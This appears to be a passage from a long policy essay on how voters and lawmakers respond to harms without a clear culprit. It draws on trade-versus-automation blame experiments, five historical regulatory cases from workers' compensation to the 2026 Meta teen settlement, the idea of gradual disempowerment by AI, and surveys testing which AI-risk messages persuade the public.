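In the summer of 2018, Di Tella and Rodrik showed Americans a short news article about a clothing factory in the town of Creekstown (*Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, 2020). In six versions, the factory was facing closure with 900 jobs at risk, and an employee warned of "devastating consequences" for the workers. Only the cause of the closure differed. In a seventh version, used for comparison, the factory made some changes and nobody lost a job.

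The participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After Di Tella and Rodrik removed those who had rushed or admitted to not paying attention, 5,685 remained, or about 800 for each version. They were younger and better educated than Americans in general. Each chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give financial assistance to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict clothing imports, for example with tariffs.

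| Cause of the closure | Wanted financial assistance | Wanted import restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| No closure (comparison group) | 68% | 10% |
| Automation | 72% | 16% |
| Lower demand for the product | 70% | 17% |
| Management failures | 74% | 12% |
| Production moving to France | 64% | 25% |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 61% | 31% |
| Production moving to Cambodia, with a mention of labour abuses | 61% | 30% |

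The assistance column for the six closures is calculated from what Di Tella and Rodrik call persuasion rates. A persuasion rate is the share of people a message wins over, among those who did not already favour the policy. In the comparison group, 68.4% favoured assistance, which left 31.6% to persuade. The persuasion rate for management failures was 18%, so that message raised support for assistance by almost 6 percentage points (18% of 31.6%).

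The workers' loss was the same in all six closures, but people wanted different responses depending on the cause. When production moved abroad, two to three times as many people wanted import restrictions as in the comparison group. Replacing "France" with "Cambodia" raised that share by six points. Management failures were the only cause that clearly increased support for assistance, but they barely changed support for import restrictions. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that this is because tariffs help employers as well as workers, and people didn't want to reward the managers.

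Comparing the automation and management-failure groups is especially useful because both read about automation, but only the second had somebody to blame. In both articles, the company's spokesman said it had been investing in automation and would move the work to its other plants in the country. The management article added that the factory had suffered "a number of management failures". About 13% of the automation group and 14% of the management group wanted the government to do nothing, so having somebody to blame did not make people keener on action. It did make them less keen on tariffs. This isn't quite the missing test, because the management failures were also new information about the cause.

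The three options limit what the experiment can show. Anyone who switched to import restrictions had to give up assistance, even if they wanted both. Nobody could choose to tax robots, slow down automation or penalise the company. Tariffs also address outsourcing more directly than automation, so some of the difference may come from people sensibly matching the remedy to the cause.

### Blaming trade and immigration for automation

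The political scientist Nicole Wu looked for misplaced blame among workers whose own jobs were at risk from automation. In a national survey from the 2016 US election, 2,652 people described their jobs in enough detail for Wu to match them with estimates of how easily computers could take over each occupation. Workers in the more vulnerable jobs were more opposed to free trade agreements and to immigration, even after Wu accounted for education, party, nationalism and other influences. The pattern also held among workers such as teachers and restaurant servers, whose jobs face little threat from imports.

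When the survey asked for the most important problem facing the country, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. Wu concluded that anxious workers were blaming foreigners for a threat that came from machines. This is plausible, but the survey measured workers' views on trade and immigration, not whom they blamed for their insecurity. People in jobs that are easy to automate may also differ from other workers in ways that Wu could not measure.

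Experiments are better suited to testing the effect of blame. *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss* (Mutz, 2021) reports two, one on a nationally representative sample. Mutz varied whether people attributed lost jobs to trade or to automation. This affected their support for international trade, how upset they were about the losses, and whether they believed tariffs could bring manufacturing jobs back. Among white Americans, attributing even a single lost job to trade strengthened the sense of national superiority.

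It is harder to change people's minds with general information about automation. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported on three studies by Baobao Zhang, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She gave people evidence that automation threatened jobs much more than immigration or trade did, but they didn't change their views on immigration or trade.

Zhang's result doesn't necessarily contradict Mutz's, because Zhang told people about a broad risk and hoped they would reconsider their existing opinions, while Mutz influenced how people explained losses that had already happened. If that difference matters, an explanation will do more good when people first hear of a loss than as a correction years later.

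### Inferring a culprit from a victim

Some psychologists think people look for a culprit because they picture any wrong as involving two parties, one who acts and one who suffers. On this theory, people who see only the sufferer tend to infer that somebody must have acted. As in the Knobe effect, harm makes people readier to see intent, but here they also have to come up with the culprit.

In 2010 the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner tested the theory with a story about a family picnicking in a valley when the water rises. In its four versions, the flood either spoiled the family's lunch or drowned them all, and a dam worker either had or had not caused it. Participants held God most responsible when the family drowned and no human was to blame.

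Di Tella and Rodrik's automation article offers an indirect test with a human culprit. It didn't mention foreign companies, and the work was going to other plants in the same country, but 16% of its readers wanted import restrictions, compared with 10% of the comparison group. Di Tella and Rodrik didn't ask whom readers blamed, so the extra six in every hundred may have inferred a foreign culprit or may have seen restrictions as a way to help a struggling industry. Most readers of the automation article chose financial assistance, which doesn't require a culprit.

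The main criticism of Gray's theory is that it stretches the idea of harm too far. Psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham argue that people also judge actions by standards such as loyalty and purity. If defenders can redescribe every breach of those standards as a harm to someone, almost no result could count against the theory.

The picnic study is also hard to apply to job losses because it asked about God, and many participants already believed that God controlled the weather. People who have no obvious suspect often accept that they had bad luck, as the residents beside the drained marsh did at first. So people are probably more receptive to an accusation when there is a victim, but somebody usually has to suggest whom to accuse. American workers in 2016 had heard politicians talk a great deal about China, Mexico and immigrants, and very little about robots.

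### Other reasons why people blame trade more than technology

Automation may also draw less attention and anger than outsourcing in real life because it can be harder to notice. A robot can take over one task at a time, while outsourcing can empty a whole factory. But visibility can't explain why people's reactions differed in Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, where every closure was equally sudden and visible.

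People may also blame technology less than trade because technology makes their lives easier. Wu cites a 2011 survey in which only 6.9% of Americans thought more emphasis on developing technology would be bad. But Magistro, Borwein and colleagues point out in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* that both AI and globalisation promise new jobs and lower prices, and both can displace workers. The benefits can explain the difference in blame only if people value them more when they come from technology, or care who receives them.

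Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) suggest that people might care whether jobs are lost to robots or to other countries because of economic nationalism and comparative advantage (what a country produces relatively cheaply). Rich countries have plenty of capital and expensive labour, so an American may see a factory full of robots as the country playing to its strengths, and a factory that moves to Cambodia as the country losing. Chaudoin and Mangini also observe that a better safety net could help manufacturing workers whichever was more to blame, yet voters and politicians argue about the cause as if no remedy could address both.

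Uncertainty about who will lose their jobs could also matter. In a 2016 poll, two thirds of Americans expected machines to do much of the work humans do within fifty years, but four fifths of workers thought their own jobs would still exist. People who don't expect to be victims have little reason to demand protection or look for a culprit. For *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation. This changed how much taxation and government support the workers wanted. A campaign might therefore influence what people want from government by making the risk personal, without naming a villain.

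Party loyalties had a large effect in Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment. The automation article raised support for import restrictions from 17% to 25% among people who had supported Donald Trump in 2016, but only from 7% to 8% among those who had supported Hillary Clinton. The outsourcing articles raised it by 33 points among Trump supporters and 9 points among Clinton supporters. If readers had simply inferred that someone was to blame because someone was hurt, the two groups should have reacted more alike. Trump supporters had heard their candidate blame trade for factory closures, although some may have chosen him because they already agreed. Party loyalty wasn't the only influence, since Clinton supporters who read about outsourcing wanted restrictions about as often as Trump supporters who hadn't read about a closure.

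Finally, people may blame trade because the cause is unclear. Technology can make outsourcing easier by reducing the skill a task requires, and industrial robots have displaced the most workers in places that were also vulnerable to imports. Di Tella and Rodrik cite an estimate that competition from China accounted for about 10% of American manufacturing job losses in the 2000s, or at most nearly 20% when indirect effects are included. A worker could therefore have been right to blame China for a particular factory closure, even though Chinese competition didn't cause most of the job losses.

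These explanations are compatible, and no experiment has compared them all. The party differences suggest that whom people blame depends a good deal on which culprits they have already heard about. That would also explain why a story about technology can go years without a villain and then quickly gain one when a party finds it useful.

### Whether voters want action without a villain

The weaker reaction to automation doesn't mean people see it as fate. For *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes* (2025), Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc asked 3,500 Americans in December 2021 and January 2022 to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 employees. They randomly varied whether the company was moving production abroad, replacing workers with new technology or going bankrupt. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that political leaders should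 prevent such layoffs.

Compared with bankruptcy, outsourcing increased the demand for political action by 14 percentage points and automation increased it by 9. This is encouraging for anyone who wants action on a harm without a villain, because automation had almost two thirds of the effect of outsourcing without a foreign culprit or a corrupt manager. Stone's claim that complex causes work much like accidents in politics would suggest a smaller effect for automation.

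Participants also rated how good various politicians would be at preventing the layoffs, including one who doesn't feel constrained by the rules, one who thinks force is sometimes necessary, and one who helps local people even if it upsets the rest of the country. Outsourcing raised the ratings of these three by about 5%, while automation had no detectable effect. A foreign culprit may therefore increase the demand for action somewhat, but it may also make people more tolerant of leaders who break rules. McGill University's headline, *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026), goes further than the experiment, because Baccini and colleagues didn't observe any votes.

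Politicians have to decide whether to campaign on this demand. Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation*, note that technology has been less of a party issue than other economic shocks, but that parties have a growing incentive to claim it as AI advances. A candidate can promise directly to protect workers, or can borrow the language that populists and nationalists use against globalisation, which is likely to work only if voters see technology in a similar way. Both approaches are easier with outsourcing, because a candidate can promise a tariff and point to a foreign rival. A candidate who promises to stop automation can't do it by restricting trade, and must explain why the country should give up a better machine.

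Baccini and colleagues finished their survey ten months before the release of ChatGPT, and AI may have changed the answers since. "New technology" in a survey question has no owner, but the best-known AI systems belong to famous companies with famous chief executives, as the report by Sanders's staff shows, so voters who want to blame someone for job losses no longer have to look abroad. In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, blaming managers at home led to more support for displaced workers than for tariffs, and blaming AI companies might have the same effect. It might also lead to demands for penalties, which weren't an option in that experiment.

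### When someone else supplies the villain

People who describe a harm without a villain can't control what others add. In November 2018, General Motors announced that it would stop production at several North American plants. Brutger and Guisinger (2021) studied the coverage and found that some news outlets printed little more than the announcement, while others included explanations from Trump, the company or the unions. Readers could therefore blame different culprits for the same closures, depending on the outlet. Local papers such as the *Detroit Free Press* gave more space to the workers and their unions. Financial and industry outlets concentrated on the company's savings and on government policy, and more political ones on Trump's promises to save American jobs. Canadian papers covered a backlash against both the Conservatives and the Liberals.

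Something similar could happen at the benefits office. Suppose researchers correctly explain how the budget, the software and the grant formula led to carers losing their payments, without accusing anyone. A politician could then tell residents that immigrants had used up the money. That would be false, but the carers really are short of money, and many residents may have heard the accusation before. If they believed it, they would ask for fewer immigrants, and the formula would stay the same.

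The case for leaving out a villain depends on whether anyone else is offering one. If nobody is, an account without a villain may be enough, since Baccini and colleagues found considerable demand for action on automation. If a party already blames a group that fits the facts badly, saying nothing about blame gives that party an advantage. The researchers could reduce that advantage without inventing a villain by saying from the start that the grant formula is preventing the payments, that the finance ministry can change the formula, and that immigration had nothing to do with the problem. Mutz's results give some reason to think that an early explanation would help, but no experiment seems to have tested whether it would still persuade people once a politician offered somebody to blame.

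## How earlier harms without a clear culprit reached the law

An experiment can show how people react to a story over a few weeks at most. Laws take years, so past cases are a better guide to how a harm without a clear culprit leads to a law. Five such cases are workplace injuries in the United States, the effects of social media on young people, the 2008 financial crisis, the year-2000 computer bug and antimicrobial resistance. For each, we can ask what causal story people told at first, who retold it, what law or rule followed, and whether that rule acted on a particular actor or on the structure, meaning the incentives that every actor faces.

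### Injuries at work

In the early 1900s, many American employers blamed nearly all work accidents on careless workers. Eastman (1910), in *Work-Accidents and the Law*, tested this claim in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and its steel mills. Her team recorded every death from a work accident between July 1906 and June 1907, a total of 526, or about one for every 475 wage-earners in the county. The investigators started from the coroner's files, then talked to families, workmates and, where companies allowed it, employers.

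Eastman had enough evidence to sort 410 of the deaths by who was responsible, if anyone was. The victim bore some responsibility in 132 of them, or 32%, far below the 95% that people commonly quoted. About 28% of the deaths were unavoidable. Those 132 victims included 22 men who were new to the job, 13 boys and four men with a physical weakness such as epilepsy. She blamed much of the remaining carelessness on long shifts, heat, noise and speed. "Under this kind of a drive, how can anybody be careful?" a mill superintendent asked her, after telling her that English mills stopped for meals while American ones never did.

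Eastman moved the blame from workers to employers only in part, though people often credit her with the whole shift. She held some employers responsible, such as a bridge company whose scaffold had a plank with an old crack in it. But by her count workmates had some responsibility in 56 deaths and foremen in 49, and many deaths had no culprit. The superintendent pointed to competition, since a mill that stopped for breakfast would have made less steel than its rivals.

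The law, however, required a culprit. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, explain that an injured worker had to prove the employer negligent. Even then, the employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, that a workmate had caused the accident or that the worker had also been careless. In seven studies from the period, between 22% and 61% of bereaved families received nothing from the employer. One of Eastman's cases was a labourer killed when a floor loaded with grain collapsed on him. A building inspector testified that the supports were obviously inadequate. The widow, who had four children and was expecting a fifth, refused an offer of $400 and sued for $20,000. After a year, the court told the jury to find for the company.

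Better lawyers would have helped that widow, but even a perfectly working fault-based system would have failed most victims. In the surveys that Fishback and Kantor collected, employers were negligent in at most 48% of accidents. Reformers therefore attacked the requirement to prove fault. The economist Henry Seager complained in *Social Insurance* that the rest of the civilised world had already discarded the law of negligence as "barbarous and out of date".

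New York acted in 1910, after a state commission with Eastman as secretary had studied the problem. Witt recounts in *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910* that the state passed the country's first modern workers' compensation law, which paid injured workers and their families regardless of fault. In the most dangerous trades, a family could receive up to $3,000 for a worker's death. The state's highest court struck the law down on 24 March 1911. The next day, a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York City killed 146 workers. In 1913, voters amended the state constitution to allow such a law. By the end of the decade, 39 other states had followed New York's example.

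Fishback and Kantor report that employers had their own reasons to accept the change, since they feared unpredictable court awards and resented how little of their insurance premiums reached injured workers. Under compensation laws, employers made smaller, predictable payments, and in return workers generally gave up the right to sue. Eastman's findings made the old system hard to defend, but the new one passed because employers and workers both expected to gain from it. It changed the structure in which employers operated, so a new owner of the same mill would have faced the same bill for each accident.

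### Social media and young people

Many adults at first saw teenagers' long hours on social media as a gradual change in habits that parents should correct. That changed in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists thousands of pages of internal documents. On one slide, the company's researchers had written that Instagram worsened body image issues for one in three teenage girls.

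Lawyers and state attorneys general turned such documents into an intentional story. Lawsuits began to accumulate in federal court in 2022 and now number in the thousands. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) describes their central claim, that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, designed its apps to keep minors hooked although it knew of the harm from its own researchers. News From The States quotes the attorney general of Washington, D.C., as saying, "Meta intentionally exploited kids for profit and then lied about it". Meta denies the allegations.

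The cases reached juries in 2026:

- **25 March:** A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing and running their platforms, and awarded a 20-year-old woman $6 million. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who linked the result to a verdict in New Mexico the day before.
- **June and July:** The judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported.
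- **18 August:** Four states opened a trial against Meta in Oakland, the first of 29 that had sued together.
- **26 August:** Meta agreed to settle with almost every state for up to $17.1 billion.
- **2 November:** Snap, the company behind Snapchat, was finalising a settlement with two teenagers during jury selection in Los Angeles, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026). Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled with them.

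The August settlement, which needed court approval, requires Meta to change its service for users under 18 as well as pay money. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for these users and a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide the number of likes from them, offer them a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm, and pay for an independent auditor.

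All of this applies to a single company, but the settlement also deals with competition. The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) reported that Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if its main rivals adopt comparable protections. If they do, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The lawyers on both sides evidently expected that teenagers would move to TikTok or Snapchat if Meta alone restricted them. Their agreement treats the harm as partly structural, although the attorneys general publicly described it as one company's deliberate deception.

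Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, note that Meta admitted no wrongdoing, that the settlement doesn't touch infinite scroll (which keeps loading new posts as someone scrolls), and that lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, compare the sum with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Spread over ten years, even the full amount comes to less than 1% of that revenue a year. The settlement also can't resolve how much social media contributes to depression among teenagers, which researchers still disagree about.

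### The financial crisis of 2008

In October 2008 Alan Greenspan, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that the country was in a "once-in-a-century credit tsunami". That story treated the crisis as an accident, and few people outside finance accepted it. Newspapers, protesters and politicians blamed greedy bankers. After the insurer AIG paid $165 million in bonuses while relying on government money, the House of Representatives voted in March 2009, by 328 to 93, to tax such bonuses at 90%. The Senate never passed the bill, but the European Union later capped bankers' bonuses, in most cases at one or two years' salary.

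Central bankers and bank supervisors told a different story, in which banks everywhere lend too much in good years and then all cut back at once. Some had argued this for years before the crisis. The lending cycle is a complex cause in Stone's sense, because no single bank controls it and a cautious bank loses customers to bolder ones during a boom.

Their remedy was part of Basel III, the international standards that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published in December 2010. The committee can't make law, so each member country has to write the standards into its own rules. Under the part that deals with booms, described in the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*, when credit is growing too fast a national authority can require banks to hold extra capital, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The authority usually announces an increase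 up to a year ahead. When the boom ends, it can cut the requirement at once, which leaves banks more room to keep lending.

A bank's own requirement is an average of the rates in the countries where it lends, weighted by how much it lends in each. Suppose 60% of a bank's relevant lending is in a country with a 2.5% buffer and the rest is in a country that has set the buffer at zero:

**(0.6 × 2.5%) + (0.4 × 0%) = 1.5%**

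If the bank has €100 billion of assets, adjusted for risk, it must hold an extra €1.5 billion of capital. A bank that falls short may go on operating, but it faces limits on what it can pay out, for example in dividends. The rate depends on where the bank lends and not on where it has its headquarters, so a foreign bank can't undercut local ones by bringing a lower requirement with it. (Countries need not recognise each other's rates above 2.5%.)

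The rule acts on the structure, so it works the same way whoever runs the banks, and nobody has to prove that any banker was greedy. The buffer took full effect in January 2019, and countries are still adopting it. *BSP to finally enforce tighter capital buffer rules on banks* (2026) reports that the Philippine central bank set up its version in May 2026, requiring extra capital even in normal times. The Basel Committee (2024) noted that more countries had chosen a rate above zero for normal times. But expert bodies can also leave a power unused. In February 2026 the Swiss authorities had a 2.5% buffer on home loans but a general buffer of zero, according to the Swiss National Bank's *Basel III countercyclical capital buffer* (2026). The US Federal Reserve had not raised its buffer above zero by the end of 2025.

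Public anger at bankers probably helped the specialists by making it harder for banks to resist higher capital requirements. It is unclear how much it helped, because the crisis also cost governments so much money that they would have had a reason to act even if the public had blamed nobody.

### The year-2000 fault

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often stored years as two digits because memory was expensive. A computer that read "00" as 1900 could miscalculate a pension or reject a delivery. In Stone's terms this was an inadvertent cause, since the programmers had sensibly saved money and mostly assumed someone would replace their software long before 2000. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about the fault in print in the 1970s, with little effect. The consultant Peter de Jager got more attention with his 1993 article "Doomsday 2000".

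De Jager and others made the problem seem more urgent without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on repairs, and the research firm Gartner put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. Most of this was money organisations spent on their own systems. Banks asked borrowers whether they were ready, large firms asked their suppliers, and insurers wrote year-2000 losses out of their policies, which left customers to bear the risk. Congressman Stephen Horn gave federal agencies school-style grades for their progress.

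Congress passed two laws that made blame harder to assign. The first, in October 1998, protected companies that shared information about their readiness in good faith, because many had kept quiet for fear that their statements would be used in court. The second, in July 1999, gave a company up to 90 days to deal with a fault before a lawsuit could go ahead, and limited punitive damages against small businesses. Both laws changed what a company risked when it admitted a problem.

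The new year brought few serious failures. In one, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Sceptics have argued ever since that much of the spending was wasted, pointing to countries such as Italy that started late, spent less and also had little trouble. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on old computers and could use software that others had already repaired. Either way, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars to prevent a harm that had no villain.

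### Antimicrobial resistance

Antimicrobial resistance develops when bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless patients could breed resistant bacteria by taking too little of it. In this early story, resistance was partly an accident of nature and partly the fault of patients. The list of contributors now also includes doctors who prescribe antibiotics for viruses, farmers who give them to healthy animals, and investors who avoid new antibiotics because doctors rightly keep them in reserve, so few are sold. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and went bankrupt the following year.

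In 2014 Jim O'Neill, an economist leading a review for the British government, estimated that antimicrobial resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050 and cost the world economy $100 trillion in total. Epidemiologists criticised the assumptions behind the estimate, but politicians often quoted it. The UN General Assembly held its first high-level meeting on antimicrobial resistance in 2016.

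A second meeting, in September 2024, produced a declaration with targets. Governments agreed to cut annual deaths associated with resistant bacteria by 10% by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019 to about 4.5 million. They also set a goal of raising $100 million to help at least 60% of countries have funded national plans by then. Negotiators removed a proposed target of cutting antibiotic use in farming by 30%. The declaration isn't legally binding, so governments face no penalty under it for missing the targets.

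Delivery looked poor by the end of 2025. The World Health Organization had earlier found that 178 countries had national plans to tackle drug resistance, but only about one in ten had budgeted money for them. In July 2025 the British government said it would stop paying for the Fleming Fund, a £265 million programme that helped poorer countries track resistance. That October the WHO reported that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 had been resistant to standard antibiotics. Resistance had risen since 2018 in more than 40% of the combinations of bacteria and drugs that it monitors.

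Some national and regional rules have achieved more. The European Union banned antibiotics as growth promoters in farm animals in 2006. England's health service now pays a fixed yearly fee for some new antibiotics regardless of how much it uses, so their makers can earn money even when doctors hold the drugs in reserve. This payment model changes the incentive behind the shortage of new antibiotics, but one country's fees are too small to sustain a worldwide industry.

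### The five cases side by side

| Case | First story | Who retold it | Law or rule | What it acted on | Main pressure for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Injuries at work** | Workers were careless | Eastman, reformers and state commissions | No-fault compensation, from 1910 | Structure: every employer in a covered trade | Counts of the dead, a factory fire, employers' fear of lawsuits |
| **Social media** | Habits drifted and parents should step in | A former employee, lawyers and attorneys general | $6 million verdict and a settlement of up to $17.1 billion, 2026 | One company, with terms that tighten if rivals join | A villain, backed by internal documents |
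| **2008 crisis** | A rare financial disaster | The public blamed bankers; specialists blamed the credit cycle | Basel III capital buffer, agreed in 2010 | Structure: all banks that lend in a country | Huge losses, public anger and an expert body |
| **Year-2000 fault** | A sensible shortcut with a side effect | Consultants, auditors and legislators | Two US laws on disclosure and lawsuits, 1998 and 1999 | Structure: the legal risk of admitting a fault | A fixed date and each organisation's own losses |
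| **Antimicrobial resistance** | Nature, helped by careless patients | Doctors and economists | UN declaration, 2024 | Very little, because it doesn't bind anyone | A forecast of deaths |

Only the social media case depended mainly on a villain, and its outcome is the most closely tied to a single actor. In the other cases that led to binding rules, the rules applied to everyone, including people nobody had accused. The three rules that restrict or charge companies also address the fear of losing out to rivals. Compensation laws covered all employers in a trade within a state, the capital buffer also applies to cross-border loans, and Meta's strictest limits do not take effect until its competitors adopt similar ones.

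### What can replace a villain

A villain helps campaigners by attracting attention, making a demand urgent, giving them someone to address and suggesting who should pay. Campaigners can achieve each of these in other ways.

A deadline makes a demand urgent. Nobody could postpone 1 January 2000, and every manager knew that a delay would be obvious on that day. The UN's 2030 target is a much weaker deadline, because the harm doesn't suddenly arrive in 2030 and governments chose the date themselves.

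Numbers attract attention and let people compare. Eastman's count of the dead worked well because legislators had a specific law to change and a model for the new one in Europe. O'Neill's forecast was far larger but brought mostly promises, since no office had both the power and the money to act on it worldwide. The difference suggests that a number helps get a harm onto the policy agenda, but that little else happens until someone has a concrete proposal and the authority to carry it out.

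An expert body with powers gives campaigners somebody to address and can keep working after public attention has moved on. Bank supervisors were still extending the capital buffer in 2026, long after most voters had stopped thinking about the crisis. But few outsiders will notice if the experts do nothing.

The most reliable substitute for a clear culprit is probably a company, insurer or government department that loses money from the harm. Employers wanted an end to unpredictable lawsuits, and firms with faulty software faced losses of their own. No such organization loses enough money from antimicrobial resistance to fill this role. A farm or a hospital saves money by using antibiotics freely and bears only a tiny part of the harm from the resulting resistance.

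### What five chosen cases cannot show

All five harms reached a policy agenda, which is why people have written so much about them. We can't use them to estimate how often harms without a villain get that far, because the harms that never did are missing, and some of those are almost invisible. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed a law against the pollution in 1949, but Gary didn't until 1962. Crenson argued that the reputation of Gary's dominant employer, US Steel, was enough to discourage people from raising the subject. A researcher looking only at laws and public disputes would have found nothing to study in Gary for those thirteen years.

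Whether a case looks like a success also depends on when it is judged. Antimicrobial resistance looked like a complete failure in 1990, and may look like a success in 2050. The cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a villain. The year-2000 fault had no villain, but it also had a known technical solution, which antimicrobial resistance lacks. And a new rule can fail to reduce the harm. Fishback's earlier research on coal mining found that deaths rose after states introduced workers' compensation, perhaps because miners who could count on a payment took more risks to dig more coal.

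The cases show that governments and companies can act on a harm that has no villain, but they are weaker evidence of how likely such action is. They also suggest what to look for in gradual disempowerment.

### Which substitutes gradual disempowerment has

Forecasters publish dates for when AI will gain new abilities, and revise them with every new model, but no one can name the day on which people will have lost too much influence. In the benefits office, the decisive moment came in year 4, with a new grant formula that looked like an ordinary budget decision. Legislators can create deadlines, for example by making such a formula expire after three years unless parliament renews it. That would at least force a debate, though parliament could renew the formula without much thought.

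One part of the harm, the thirty-four caseworker posts that the manager left vacant, is easy to count, but there is no accepted measure of how much influence people have lost. Researchers could build a rough one for the office by checking how many of the policy changes that the council votes for in a year alter the payments. The year 6 vote for carers would have counted as a failure. A similar measure for a whole culture is much harder to imagine.

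Existing expert bodies cover parts of the problem. A national audit office could test whether automated benefits offices still follow new instructions, and competition authorities can act against a dominant supplier. No institution is responsible for protecting human influence over the economy, culture and the state together, and none has a tool as simple as a capital requirement. An expert body would also have to avoid relying on AI so heavily that people lost influence over its own work.

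The greatest weakness is that those best placed to pay for a remedy have reasons to oppose it, because companies and ministries usually gain from each step of automation. Insurers may even encourage automation. They pay for errors, and the automated office makes fewer than its caseworkers did, so an insurer might offer the city a lower premium for removing its last six caseworkers. Workers lose from the start, and they can strike for a remedy, as the unions of the 1910s could, but only while employers still need them.

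The Meta settlement and the capital buffer offer one more useful precedent. Some of those who automate would prefer to go more slowly but fear their rivals. A city council that wants to keep its caseworkers can't afford to do so alone, but it might welcome a rule that funds caseworkers in every city. OpenAI's leaders have described similar pressure between companies and countries. People in this position could support a common rule without anyone accusing them of anything, provided that somebody drafts one. A rule for the benefits office would be easy to draft, because a change to the grant formula would achieve most of what is needed. Gradual disempowerment as a whole still has no ready model like the European compensation laws that American reformers could copy.

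## Which stories about AI have moved voters and politicians

A parliament is unlikely to rewrite a grant formula, or pass any wider rule on AI, unless voters or politicians ask for it. Academics, campaigners and polling firms have tested which stories about AI persuade these groups. Most of these tests compare whole messages that differ in several ways at once, so they are fair evidence of which messages people respond to but much weaker evidence of why.

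### Job losses and other everyday harms

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician, or no statement. The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new and better jobs and promised to promote AI. The balanced one combined both messages.

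Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement raised it by about 11 points in Italy, 6 in the United States and less than 3 in Germany, where the difference could have been chance. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect.

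No statement made people more willing to act. Participants could choose one of three petitions on Change.org, and 45% of those who had read no statement were willing to sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered that share by about 3 points. The pessimistic statement, which was the closest to a campaign speech against AI, made no clear difference, so the paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is too broad. Across all the groups, about 43% said they would sign but only about 3% did, so willingness is also a poor guide to action.

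None of the statements has a real villain. The pessimistic and balanced ones mention "tech tycoons", but only as the people who will receive most of the benefits, not as the cause of the job losses. There is little sign that mentioning them mattered. Among participants who said they had paid full attention, support for regulating or breaking up big technology companies rose by 2.5 points after the pessimistic statement and by 2.4 points after the optimistic one, which doesn't mention tycoons. The balanced statement raised it by 4.8 points.

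Campaigners have tested messages about a wider range of harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by staff of the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets.

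Messages about jobs did best. Messages about children did almost as well and had the most consistent results, which suggests that their exact wording mattered less. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity), and those about existential risk did worst.

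This method can only rank messages against each other, so even the top-ranked message might not move anyone to act. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That fits the larger experiment, in which a speech about job losses raised demand for intervention but not willingness to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will lead to demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, but they didn't test this.

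### Warnings and a real incident

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans, both men and women, gave running ratings of scripts about AI risk, a method known as dial testing. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

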